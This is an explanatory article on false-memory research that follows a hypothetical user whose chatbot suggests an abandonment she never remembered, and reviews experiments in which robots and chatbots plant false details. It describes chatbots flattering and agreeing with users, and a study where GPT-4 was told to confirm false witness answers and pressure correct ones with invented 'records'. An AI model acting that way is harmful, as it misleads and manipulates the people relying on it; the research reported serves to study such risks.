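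By this pattern, Ruth's second conversation about her father would strengthen her belief more than her tenth. However, all the repetitions in these experiments came within an hour, and hers are weeks apart. Hassan and Barber expect spaced repetitions to have a larger effect and mention their own preliminary results that support this. They also describe a study in which readers saw the same claim up to seven times in a newspaper interview. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which worked against belief. A chatbot that kept raising the father's departure unprompted might make Ruth suspicious in the same way. She is less likely to be suspicious if she raises it herself and the chatbot agrees.

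### How far knowing better protects

Hassan and Barber cite work by Lisa Fazio and colleagues in which repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the same effect for claims that opposed people's views. Researchers agree less about absurd claims. Hassan and Barber cite evidence that repetition raises belief even in "The earth is a perfect square", while Ye and colleagues note that it hasn't reliably done so for extremely implausible statements. Ruth's case isn't that implausible, because fathers do walk off after quarrels.

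Using knowledge makes more difference than having it. In the pooled data, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations when participants judged the truth of each statement on first reading, and 0.47 when they only read the statements. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging a statement prompts people to use what they know. But the benefit seems to fade after about two days, and it depends on having relevant knowledge. If Ruth had asked herself on the first evening whether the chatbot's suggestion was true, she would have had little to check it against, though her sister might have known about the jetty.

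Clearly telling people that a statement is false when they first encounter it can reverse the effect of repetition. In studies that did this, people on average rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. Telling people that a source was unreliable worked well in these studies, but some of the cues were unusually simple, such as a rule that everything said in a female voice is false. Ruth has no such rule for a chatbot, because it is right much of the time. The protection may also depend on whether people still remember the warning about the source when they judge a statement.

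The illusory truth effect alone can't give Ruth a memory. It could take her from thinking her father might have left to thinking he did. That would be a false belief, but it would be a source misattribution only if she also got its origin wrong.

### When the message outlasts the doubt

People who distrust a source may discount its message at first and come to accept it later, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on questions such as whether atomic submarines were feasible. Some articles were attributed to a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others to a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources persuaded more students at first. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with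 the distrusted ones had risen.

Many of the students could still name the source of the articles when asked, but they seem to have stopped connecting it with the content. Two years later, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the source before measuring their opinions, and the original difference returned. The sleeper effect is therefore not always a source misattribution. A person may hold the opinion without thinking about where it came from, yet still name the source correctly if asked.

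Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, and in 1974 Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald asked whether it was time to abandon the idea. In 1988 a team led by Anthony Pratkanis that included Greenwald found the effect reliably under narrower conditions. Participants had to pay attention to the arguments, learn only afterwards that there was reason to doubt them, and then rate how trustworthy the source was. The team proposed that the arguments and the reason for doubt influence opinion separately, and that the influence of the doubt fades faster.

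Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the available studies in 2004 and found much the same conditions. Agreement grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubting them had a strong initial effect. It grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message rather than before it.

Ruth meets some of these conditions. She is thinking hard about something that matters to her, and the explanation for her dislike of waiting may have seemed like a strong argument. But she knew from the start that she was talking to a chatbot, so her reason for doubt came before the suggestion, and the sleeper effect is weaker in that order. The doubt would come second if she noticed the line on the screen saying that the chatbot can make mistakes only after the suggestion had persuaded her. Repeated conversations may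 also work against the effect, since she is reminded where the idea came from each time she opens the chat. Her doubt would be more likely to fade in the months after she stopped discussing the lake with the chatbot, especially if she kept thinking about it on her own.

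## Can imagining or interpreting an event make it seem remembered?

When Ruth thinks about the lake without the chatbot, she still pictures her father walking away. Picturing an event can make people more confident that it happened, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation. Garry, Manning, Loftus and colleagues coined the term in *Imagination inflation* (1996), where they measured the effect for childhood events.

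They gave 38 college students a list of 40 such events, including breaking a window with one's hand. The students rated each event from 1 (definitely did not happen to me) to 8 (definitely did). Two weeks later, the students imagined four of eight target events that people tend to rate as unlikely. The researchers then pretended to have mislaid the first questionnaires and asked everyone to fill them in again. This gave them before-and-after ratings for every event, imagined or not.

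Among the events that students first rated 4 or lower, confidence rose for 34% of the imagined ones and 25% of the others. Confidence therefore rose for about 38 of the 112 imagined events in this group, compared with about 28 if they had risen at the same rate as the others, so imagining made a difference of roughly ten ratings. Few students ended up certain, since only six imagined events and two of the others jumped to the top of the scale.

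### Imagining small actions

In *Imagination inflation for action events*, Goff and Roediger (1998) looked for something closer to a memory than a higher rating is, using actions that they could watch people perform. In the first session, participants heard statements such as "Break the toothpick". They performed some of these actions, imagined performing others and only listened to the rest. In the second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined various actions one, three or five times, including some new ones. In the final session, they had to pick out the actions from the first session and say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one in that session.

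The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it in the first. This was true even of actions that hadn't come up in the first session. The final test was a source test, so these errors are source misattributions.

Thomas and Loftus (2002), in *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination*, ran a similar experiment in which 210 people imagined ordinary actions and odd ones, such as sitting on dice. Repeated imagining again led to more false claims two weeks later. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, researchers took people on a walk around a campus and found that imagining an action once was enough to produce false recollections. Participants who imagined the experimenter acting, rather than themselves, made the same kind of error. Their case is closer to Ruth's, since she pictures her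 father.

People probably confused these actions with real ones because they had recently done or seen similar things in the same setting, and because even sitting on dice is plausible in an experiment full of strange instructions. They have no such recent experiences to confuse with a childhood event, and repeated imagining seems to matter less for it. Three of the studies that Brewin and Andrews reviewed varied how often people imagined childhood events, up to five times. None found that belief rose significantly more for imagined events than for events people had not imagined.

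The viewpoint may matter more than the number of repetitions. In two experiments in the same review, belief in the imagined event rose significantly only when people pictured themselves from the outside, as another person would see them. People often recall old events from this viewpoint and recent ones through their own eyes, so an outside view may make an imagined scene seem more like an old memory. If Ruth sees herself as a small girl on the shore, from the outside, the scene looks as she expects a memory from age seven to look.

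### Would the ratings have risen anyway?

In 2001, Kathy Pezdek and R. M. Eddy argued that imagination inflation was a statistical artefact caused by regression to the mean. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, so someone whose first rating is unusually low for them will probably give a higher one the second time, whatever happened in between. Researchers in this field mostly study events with low first ratings, so those ratings should drift upward even if nobody imagines anything.

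For example, suppose 200 people rate how likely it is that they once broke a window. Each person's ratings would average 3 over many days, but on any given day half the people answer 2 and half answer 4. A researcher takes the 100 who answered 2 and asks them again two weeks later. Half now answer 4, so the group's average rises from 2 to 3. If the researcher also asked the 100 who first answered 4, half would now answer 2, and that group's average would fall to 3.

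Pezdek and Eddy repeated the 1996 experiment, with some changes, on 43 students and 32 older adults. Low ratings rose and high ratings fell for the imagined events, the target events that people hadn't imagined, and the rest of the list. Pezdek and Eddy concluded that drift alone explained the result.

But drift can't explain a difference between imagined and unimagined events. Suppose half the people in each invented group imagine breaking the window, and imagining it adds half a point to their rating.

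| Invented group | First rating | Second rating, not imagined | Second rating, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered low at first | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Answered high at first | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Drift affects both right-hand columns equally, so the half-point difference between them must come from imagining. Maryanne Garry and four colleagues made this argument in their reply to Pezdek and Eddy. The table also shows why a fall in high ratings doesn't rule out an effect of imagining. In the bottom row, the imagined event's rating falls from 4 to 3.5, but it would have fallen to 3 without imagining.

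In Pezdek and Eddy's data, low initial ratings rose by an average of 1.13 points for events people had imagined and 0.68 for events they hadn't. Drift can account for the 0.68, leaving 0.45 that might be due to imagining, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. They also expected a real effect to be larger in older adults, who are worse at telling what they saw from what they imagined, but it wasn't. Garry's team answered that imagining may work by making an event feel familiar, and that familiarity changes little with age. *Imagination and Memory*, a review from around that time, found evidence for both source confusion and familiarity as explanations.

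Brewin and Andrews later tested the objection on nine data sets that showed a significant effect. If drift were responsible, confidence in the unimagined events should have risen too. It rose in five data sets and fell in four, so drift probably contributed little.

A recent registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before data collection, also found the effect. In *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025), 279 people in Poland rated their confidence that childhood events had happened to them, imagined three of six target events about a week later, and repeated the ratings after another week. Confidence rose by 0.74 points for imagined events and 0.18 for the others.

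### How far imagining moves people

The difference in the Polish study, about half a point on an eight-point scale, is typical. Of the 17 datasets that Brewin and Andrews could use for a proper test, 11 showed significant inflation. In 13 of the 14 that reported averages, imagining added a point or less and the average stayed in the lower half of the scale. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 still thinks the event probably didn't happen, but is less sure.

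The exception is a study in which ratings of imagined events rose from about 2 to about 5.5. Its events were vaguer than usual, such as giving someone a gift for no special reason, so imagining one may have reminded people of a real occasion. In an earlier study, Giuliana Mazzoni and Amina Memon ruled out real memories by asking people to imagine having a skin sample taken from a little finger, a medical procedure never used in the country where the study took place. People's confidence that it had happened to them still rose, but by less than half a point.

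Only three of the data sets also measured whether people felt they remembered the events. Imagining raised these ratings in two of them, but neither study reported how many people had a clear memory. So the evidence on childhood events is mostly about belief.

It is also hard to predict who will be affected. Dudek and Polczyk found no reliable link with vivid mental imagery or a tendency to become absorbed in experiences. Making participants doubt their own memory beforehand didn't reliably change the effect either. In *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, Nichols and Loftus (2019) compared an imagination exercise with a misinformation task and a word-list task, and found that susceptibility to the other two kinds of false memory didn't predict susceptibility to the imagination effect.

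### Being told what a dream means

An expert can also suggest an event by interpreting something else, such as a dream. In *Dream interpretation and false beliefs* (Mazzoni, Malvagia and colleagues, 1999), each participant described a recent dream to a clinician, who explained it as a sign that something mildly traumatic had happened to them before the age of three, such as being lost for a long time or feeling abandoned by their parents. Participants had earlier denied having such an experience, but most became more confident that they had.

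In *Changing Beliefs and Memories Through Dream Interpretation*, Mazzoni, Loftus and colleagues (1999) had some participants' dreams interpreted to suggest that they had experienced an event, such as being harassed by a bully. These participants' confidence that the event had happened rose by 1.15 points, while the control group's fell by 0.47. About half of those who became more confident also reported concrete memories.

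Those reports are weaker evidence than they seem. According to Brewin and Andrews, 44% of the people whose dreams had been interpreted showed some sign of a memory, but most of what they described was clearly speculation or came from a later age. Adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three, so a genuine memory was very unlikely. A false memory was also harder to produce, because people don't expect to remember that far back.

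People can also form false memories from dreams that no one has interpreted for them. Mazzoni and Loftus (1996) found in *When dreams become reality* that people mistook words from their own dreams for words they had studied earlier, and said they actually remembered studying them.

Other researchers left out the dream and told participants that some event had probably happened in their childhood, often claiming that a computer program had reached this conclusion. This method, called false feedback, raised belief somewhat more than imagining did in the studies Brewin and Andrews reviewed. In eight data sets, average belief rose by more than two points in at least one group, and six of those studies had also asked people to imagine the event. Only one of the 11 with smaller rises had done so. The studies differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that false feedback and imagining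 raise belief more together than either does alone.

Giving people a reason for an event also seems to make them more likely to believe it happened to them. In two experiments, participants learned that a certain medical screening had been common when they were children. This reliably raised their belief that they had been screened only when the researchers also gave a reason for the screening. Even then, participants' ratings of how well they remembered the screening didn't rise.

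Memory reports were more common when the suggestion was about food. In one experiment, 28% of people who were told they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it said they remembered this, compared with 6% of people who weren't told so. Some of these memories may have been accurate.

### When an interpretation becomes an event

*On the persuadability of memory*, a theoretical paper, considers whether changing people's memories is any more than changing their minds, and argues for distinguishing false beliefs from false memories. The dream experiments show why this distinction is useful, since persuading people that an event happened was fairly easy but getting them to recollect it was harder. An interpretation could still become a memory if the person then pictured the event it implied.

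When Ruth's chatbot linked her dislike of waiting to the lake, it was interpreting how she feels now, but the link implies that something happened when she was seven. If the link convinces her, she will believe in an event that she inferred from her dislike. Months later, she may have forgotten the inference and mistake her picture of the event for a memory.

Ruth has now reversed her reasoning. She began with her dislike of waiting and traced it to her father's leaving, but she tells her sister that she hates waiting because she remembers being left. She treats the memory as evidence for the interpretation that produced it. If her sister doubts the explanation, Ruth can reply that she remembers the event, which is much harder to argue with than a theory about why someone hates waiting.

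Ruth now has what feels like an observation. If she had only mistaken the chatbot's interpretation for her own idea, she would still have a theory, which she could drop when she heard a better one.

### Therapists who talk about repressed memories

Outside the laboratory, the person interpreting events has often been a therapist. Dudek and Polczyk describe the case of Sheri Storm, who after months of therapy came to remember her father sexually abusing her and forcing her to take part in satanic rituals. She later realized that the abuse had never happened, and found that other patients of the same therapist had similar memories.

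The psychologist Lawrence Patihis and the writer Mark Pendergrast surveyed 2,326 American adults for a study published in 2019. Nine percent said a therapist had discussed the possibility that they had repressed memories of abuse. Five percent said they had, in therapy, recovered memories of abuse that they hadn't had before. People whose therapists had raised the possibility were 20 times as likely to report recovered memories as people whose therapists hadn't. In a French survey published the same year, about 6% of people who had been in therapy reported recovered memories of sexual abuse, again more often if they had discussed repression with the therapist.

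This pattern would appear if therapists' talk of repression produced memories, but also if patients who already suspected abuse raised the subject themselves or looked for therapists known to work on it. The surveys didn't establish whether the abuse had taken place, so some of the recovered memories may be accurate. An experiment could distinguish these explanations, but no ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign patients to therapists who suggest abuse.

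The surveys also depend on the kind of judgement they investigate, because participants had to remember, sometimes decades later, what a therapist had said. Someone who has recovered a memory has had good reason to think back over those conversations, and may be wrong about whether she or the therapist first mentioned repression.

### What a chatbot could reproduce

A chatbot could reproduce nearly all of the imagination procedure. Experimenters typically tell people which aspects of the scene to focus on, then have them answer questions about the event as if it had happened, or write about it in detail. If Ruth's chatbot invites her to picture the shore and asks what her father was wearing, she does the same when she types her replies. Dudek and Polczyk's participants had no human interviewer either. They read their instructions on a screen and typed what they had imagined into a box.

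Those participants, though, thought they were practicing a way to control their dreams, so they had no reason to treat the pictures as evidence about their childhood. Ruth is trying to find out what happened at the lake, and may take each new detail as something she has just recalled. If she does, her risk is higher than theirs. Asking her to "try to remember his face" is probably riskier than asking her to "imagine how he might have looked", because it implies that there is a memory to find.

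Chatbots can also interpret a user's dream or dislike in a way that fits what the user has told them, and give a plausible reason for the interpretation. A chatbot lacks a clinician's authority, but the false feedback studies suggest that this may not matter much. People in those studies changed their beliefs because of feedback they thought came from a computer program that had analyzed their answers. Ruth could easily think that a chatbot that knows about her family has done the same with hers.

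A chatbot can combine interpretation and imagination by explaining what a feeling means and then asking the user to picture the event behind it. Some AI systems can also generate the picture, and later sections discuss this along with research on AI-edited images. None of the imagination and interpretation studies described here used a chatbot, and their participants imagined each event at most a handful of times, so they give little indication of what would happen if someone returned to the same scene every week for a year.

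## Do people adopt a conversation partner's memories, and does it matter if the partner is a machine?

When two people discuss an event they both witnessed, one may later remember a detail that only the other saw. Psychologists call this memory conformity, or social contagion of memory. Ruth's conversations with her chatbot are similar, except that the chatbot wasn't at the lake and isn't a person.

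In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each with details missing from the other. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen, while the researchers kept the others from doing so. Finally, all participants recalled the event alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported details they could only have learned from the discussion. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

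The partner really had seen these borrowed details, but other researchers have planted errors. In 2001, Henry Roediger, Michelle Meade and Erik Bergman paired each participant with a confederate, who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters. As *The Social Contagion of Memory* (Numbers, 2011) describes, the two people looked at slides of six household scenes and then took turns recalling objects aloud, six each per scene. For three of the scenes, the confederate "recalled" two objects that weren't there, one typical of the room, such as an alarm clock in the bedroom, and one less typical, such as cologne.

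Participants then wrote down, on their own, only the objects they were sure they had seen. They listed the false objects more often when the confederate had mentioned them. The effect was stronger for objects typical of the scene and for scenes shown for 15 seconds rather than 60.

*The influences of partner accuracy and partner memory ability* (Numbers, Meade and Perga, 2014) used the same scenes. When a third of the objects the confederate named were false, participants later listed 38% of those false objects. Participants listed 15% of the same objects even when the confederate made no mistakes, probably because people expect to find things like an alarm clock in a bedroom. The confederate's errors therefore added about 23 percentage points.

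Participants also marked whether they remembered something specific about each object or just knew it had been there. The confederate's errors raised "remember" answers from 4% to 11% of the planted objects and "know" answers from 11% to 28%. So most of the increase came from objects people were sure they had seen but couldn't recall seeing in any detail.

### Agreeing with someone and remembering what they said

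In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues (2009) give three reasons why a witness might repeat what another witness said. She may not want to disagree, she may think the other person is right, or she may have come to remember it herself. To illustrate the first, they describe a friend who tells an amusing story, gets a few details wrong, and turns to you to confirm it. You nod, because correcting the story would be rude and the details don't matter.

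A 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues shows that higher stakes affect politeness and trust differently. Participants had to pick a culprit from a line-up, and a confederate gave wrong answers. When the task was easy, people sometimes went along with an answer they knew was wrong, but less often if they thought the police and courts would use the results. When the task was hard, higher stakes made people rely more on the confederate, because they wanted to be right but doubted their own memory.

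Researchers can remove much of the social pressure to agree by testing people alone or letting them answer in secret. Wright and colleagues report that conformity is still large under these conditions, so politeness isn't the main explanation. But someone who answers alone may still repeat a partner's detail because she trusts that partner.

Micah Edelson and colleagues (2011) showed thirty adults a documentary-style film and tested their memory of it over two weeks. In one test, participants saw false answers that other viewers had supposedly given, and they went along with these about 70% of the time. The researchers later told them that the answers had been random, which removed the reason to trust them, and tested them again. Participants kept about 41% of the errors.

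Brain scans showed more activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, when people made errors that would last than when they made errors they would later drop. Roediger and McDermott (2011), in *Remember When?*, a commentary on the experiment, suggest that the temporary errors may reflect public agreement and the lasting ones private belief.

A lasting error isn't always a source misattribution, though. Someone who never knew the answer might keep the group's answer because she has no better one. A source test can help distinguish the two. In 2002, Meade and Roediger repeated the household experiment and let participants say that an object had been in the scene, that the other person had mentioned it, both, or neither. Participants still often claimed to have seen objects that only the confederate had mentioned.

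In a 2007 study, Fiona Gabbert and colleagues asked participants to circle anything in their written accounts that they remembered from the discussion but not from the event itself. Participants circled about half of the items they had wrongly reported. Many of the people who reported a partner's details in the 2003 experiment may therefore have known where those details came from.

### What makes people rely on a partner's memory

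People rely more on someone else's memory when they doubt their own. In 2012, a team led by Antonio Jaeger showed people taking a memory test answers that supposedly came from an earlier participant. People treated even unreliable answers as informative, especially when they were unsure. Ruth has good reason to doubt her memory after more than thirty years, and her chatbot's question about her father may have added to that doubt.

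People also rely on a partner who seems confident. Wright and colleagues describe an example from the investigation of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck, and two of them thought he had been alone. The third was more confident and remembered an accomplice, and after talking to this employee, the other two came to believe in the accomplice too. The FBI later concluded that the supposed accomplice was an innocent customer who had rented a different truck the next day. Chatbots can write confidently about things they have no evidence for, so Ruth's chatbot could sound as sure as the third employee.

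But people also consider whether their partner was in a position to know. In another part of their 2007 work, Gabbert and colleagues told some participants that they had viewed a scene for half as long as their partner, and others that they had viewed it for twice as long. Those who thought their partner had viewed it for longer were more likely to believe the partner. By this standard, Ruth's chatbot should have almost no influence. An AI system that had transcribed a meeting would be more like the partner with the longer view, and its users would often be right to trust it over their own memories. Roediger and McDermott point out that memory conformity is probably useful most of the time.

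People's beliefs about a whole group also affect how much its members influence them. Elin Skagerberg and Daniel Wright showed students a film of a phone theft, then a line-up that didn't include the thief. The students then learned how many other witnesses had supposedly made the same choice. When the other witnesses were police officers, agreement made students more confident in their own memory and disagreement made them less confident. Neither had an effect when the other witnesses were schoolchildren. How much Ruth's chatbot influences her may therefore depend on whether she thinks of it as an expert or as a child who talks well.

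People are poor at noticing how accurate a partner is. Numbers and colleagues varied what share of the objects suggested by the confederate were false, with 18 participants in each group.

| Confederate's suggestions that were false | Planted objects that participants later listed |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 33% | 38% |
| 66% | 39% |
| 100% | 32% |

The differences between the last three rows were not statistically significant. Participants whose partner was a confederate who was wrong every time didn't rate that person as reliably less credible. They were also about as willing to choose the same partner again if a $50 payment depended on the partner's accuracy. In another experiment, watching the partner do badly on a related memory task didn't make participants more careful. Only seeing the partner fail a practice round of the same task did, and it reduced their errors in recognizing objects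 but not in recalling them. If people can miss a partner's errors about a room they have just seen, Ruth is unlikely to notice a chatbot's errors about an evening she barely remembers.

The person who speaks first is also less likely to adopt the other's memory. Chatbots usually wait for the user to begin, which could protect users. Ruth described the shouting and the wet towels before her chatbot mentioned them. But the chatbot was the first to describe her father walking off, so she lacked that protection for this detail. A user who starts by asking a chatbot to summarize a film they have just watched lets the chatbot describe all of it first.

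People should feel less pressure to agree with a chatbot, because contradicting one isn't rude and can't damage a friendship. But approval can also influence what people report. In the McMartin preschool case, an American child abuse investigation, interviewers praised children who gave the expected answers with remarks such as "Oh, you're so smart. I knew you'd remember." Many of the children reported abuse, and prosecutors eventually dropped all the charges. Ruth is an adult and nobody is pressing her for an answer, but a chatbot may also praise her for remembering more.

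Agreement may also make a partner seem more trustworthy. Wheeler, Allan and colleagues (2013), in *Explicit Mentalizing Mechanisms and Their Adaptive Role in Memory Conformity*, found that people conform more to those whose beliefs seem to match their own. A chatbot that has sided with Ruth about her family for months could easily seem like-minded. Its agreement is also like that of the friend who nods along with the amusing story. If she treats it as confirmation, she will wrongly think someone else witnessed the scene.

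### When the partner is a machine

Early experiments suggested that people conform less when no person is in front of them. In 2002, Meade and Roediger found that participants were more likely to adopt errors from a real confederate than from a simulated one. Some of Edelson's participants saw answers supposedly generated by a computer, and they conformed less to these than to other people's answers. However, a computer that only supplies test answers is a poor stand-in for a chatbot that converses.

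Robots are a closer comparison. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes a 2013 experiment by Cindy Bethel and her team. They showed 100 people slides of a man who pretended to fix a chair and stole money and a calculator from a drawer. A human or a small NAO robot, controlled by an unseen person, then interviewed them. Some interviews included questions that mentioned objects that weren't in the slides. People who were asked these questions by a human had 40% less accurate recall than people who hadn't been misled, but the questions had no such effect when the robot asked them.

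Ten years later, in *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that a social robot, built to interact with people, influenced participants' memories as much as humans did. In two experiments with a total of 120 participants, the robot occasionally gave false information about which words participants had encountered. Participants then took a recognition test in which they had to identify the words they had really encountered. The results showed that 77% of the words the robot had misinformed them about became false memories.

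Several things could explain why the two robot studies differ. Bethel's robot was an interviewer, while the other robot acted more like a fellow participant, and people may trust a machine more to remember a list than to know about a theft. The later participants may also have been more used to talking machines, or the words may have been easier to confuse than objects in a story. One experiment in the first study and two small ones in the second are too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

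The 77% is a share of the words, not of the people, and it doesn't show how much the robot added without a comparison to how often people falsely recognize words that nobody suggested. Even without any suggestion, participants in the household experiment wrongly listed 15% of the planted objects. Some of the 77% may also reflect trust in the robot rather than memory.

Word lists also make sources easy to confuse. The words were neutral, and a word that a robot says is much like a word that a person has just studied. Ruth's chat window and her memory of the shore are easier to tell apart, at least at first. People also care more about their childhoods than about word lists, so they may check childhood memories more carefully, though they may also spend far more time imagining them. Using a scripted robot let the researchers control exactly which errors participants heard. But Ruth's chatbot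 is persuasive because it builds suggestions out of what she has told it, which the scripted robot couldn't do.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the robot could prevent false memories by admitting that it was unsure. A single warning in advance didn't help. More frequent warnings about particular words didn't reduce false memories of those words either, but they did make participants more cautious overall. More cautious people may reject some of the robot's words, but they may also reject words they really studied, so caution doesn't necessarily mean that they can tell the sources apart. The researchers recommend that conversational agents avoid giving uncertain information, or at least warn people about it often.

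Warnings can also fail when the partner is human. Meade and Roediger explicitly warned participants that the other person's answers might give them false memories, but the errors persisted. Other researchers have had more success with warnings, so the failures with the robot don't show that warnings about machines are useless. Still, the result is discouraging for Ruth, whose chatbot might say once that it can only guess about her father and then discuss his departure for weeks.

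Later work has also considered robots that people have more reason to trust. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examines how people interpret the situation and decide what to do when a family healthcare robot contradicts their memory, for example by telling someone that she hasn't taken a pill she remembers taking. The paper reviews earlier research, which found that people trust robots more when the robots are sociable and their conversation is personalized and empathetic. That research also found that clear information about a robot's abilities can help people judge when something has gone wrong. Believing a healthcare robot could be sensible if it has a record of the pills, but a chatbot can be just as personal and empathetic without any record of the event.

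In more recent experiments, people read the same misleading summary labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. This tests how much the apparent source matters, but it leaves out the conversation, in which a partner asks questions, agrees and returns to the subject.

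## What have experiments found when an AI questions or informs a witness?

The robot that misled people about word lists could only follow a script. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues seem to have run the first false memory experiment in which a chatbot composed its own replies to witnesses, described in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (August 2024). The chatbot ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Elizabeth Loftus was on the team, and the misleading questions work much like the one she asked about the red Datsun.

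Two hundred online participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a supermarket, which they couldn't pause. They then played a short game of Pac-Man and were randomly assigned to four groups of 50.

The control group had no interview. The second group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were based on a false detail. One asked about a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which moved to the next question after each answer. The fourth got them from a generative chatbot, which commented on each answer before moving on. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

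After another short break, everyone answered 25 new questions, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). A week later, 194 of them answered these questions again. The table gives the share of the five false details that each group accepted.

| Group | Accepted on the same day | Accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
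| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the day of the video, all three groups that had answered misleading questions accepted more false details than the control group. Asking the same questions through a scripted chatbot instead of a form made no reliable difference. The generative group, which also received replies, accepted more false details than the scripted group, although a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 25 experiments if the replies had no effect.

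### What the researchers told the chatbot to do

GPT-4 confirmed people's mistakes because the researchers instructed it to. In the prompt, they told it to treat the false answers to the five misleading questions as right, with phrases such as "in line with the evidence". If someone contradicted the false detail, it was to reply that their answer was "not consistent with what most people said" or something similar. They also encouraged it to add details.

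One participant answered yes to the question about the camera and the car. The chatbot said the answer was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and possibly their faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. None did, but the chatbot replied that this answer didn't match the records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that only a few people had noticed it. This participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

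Chan and colleagues call sycophancy a critical factor in their results. That fits the first exchange but not the second, since a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed that there was no tattoo. The generative chatbot gave confirmatory feedback, which had already been found to increase false memories when it came from human interviewers, and it also pressured people who were right. It confirmed correct answers to the 20 ordinary questions too, so much of what it told people was true, which may have made the rest easier to believe.

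The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do to witnesses when someone has told it to mislead them, but not how often a chatbot would do this without such instructions. Ruth's chatbot had no instructions to make her believe that her father left, and it had no police records to appeal to. The second difference is probably more important, because someone who hears from a police chatbot that her answer doesn't match the records has a fairly good reason to change it.

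### What counted as a false memory

Chan and colleagues counted any answer above the midpoint of the scale as a false memory, so a 5, the weakest yes, counted the same as a 7.

These experiments didn't include a source test. Asking "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" is better than asking whether there was a car, because it directs people to what they saw. But participants had no way to answer that the chatbot had mentioned a car and they believed it, so a yes could mean either that they remembered seeing the car or that they believed the chatbot.

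The percentages are also easy to misread. In places, Chan and colleagues write that the generative chatbot misled 36.4% of users, but the figure is a share of answers. Participants in that group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. This doesn't show how many people are vulnerable, because the average would be the same if nearly everyone had accepted one or two details or if about a third of the group had accepted all five and the others none.

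The confidence scores have a similar problem. To measure confidence, the researchers subtracted 4 from each answer that counted as a false memory, giving a score from 1 to 3. The generative group averaged 1.02 and the control group 0.475. Because the control average is below 1, the averages must include zeros for people who had no false memories. The average therefore rises when people make more errors as well as when they are surer of them, so the reported doubling of confidence with the chatbot partly reflects the increase in errors.

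They also looked for traits that made people more susceptible. People who knew less about chatbots accepted more false details, and so did people who knew more about AI in general and people who were more interested in crime investigations. The first two results suggest opposite effects of knowing about AI. These results are weak evidence, because they come from a model with 17 predictors, in which about one would look significant by chance even if none mattered. How trustworthy people found the AI made no reliable difference.

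### Why the gap narrowed after a week

On the first day, the generative group's error rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than the control group's. A week later the gap had narrowed to 16.4 points because the control group's errors had almost doubled, while the generative group's had barely changed.

By then, the generative group still had reliably more false memories than the control group, but its lead over the online form and scripted chatbot groups was no longer statistically significant. Neither was the lead of those two groups over the control group. Chan and colleagues emphasize that the generative group's errors persisted, and they suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others. But there are simpler explanations. For example, participants answered exactly the same questions twice, so some may have repeated the answer they remembered giving.

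The control group's errors also rose. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused the video with suggestions from the interview or with their own imagination, but the control group had no interview. They did take the first memory test, which asked whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car, wear a brown hoodie or have a tattoo. A week later those details may have seemed familiar, and participants could have mistaken that familiarity for a memory of the video. If so, the test caused some of the errors it was meant to count. Alternatively, participants may have forgotten more and guessed more often.

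Either way, the 16-point gap is the better estimate of the lasting effect of a 10-to-20-minute conversation with a chatbot set up to mislead. That is slightly less than one extra false detail out of five.

### When an AI summarizes what a witness saw

An AI can mislead a witness who never talks to it. Police in several US states already file reports that software drafted from body camera recordings. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno studied how accurate AI summaries of a video are and how a mistake in one affects the memory of someone who saw the event.

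The researchers used two nearly identical animated clips, each about 25 seconds long, in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a detailed blog post about the paper, they showed each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and asked for factual summaries without speculation. Of the 20 summaries, 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

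Each summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of the summaries added something that wasn't in the clip, such as extra vehicles or pedestrians. According to one summary, the pedestrian never entered the road.

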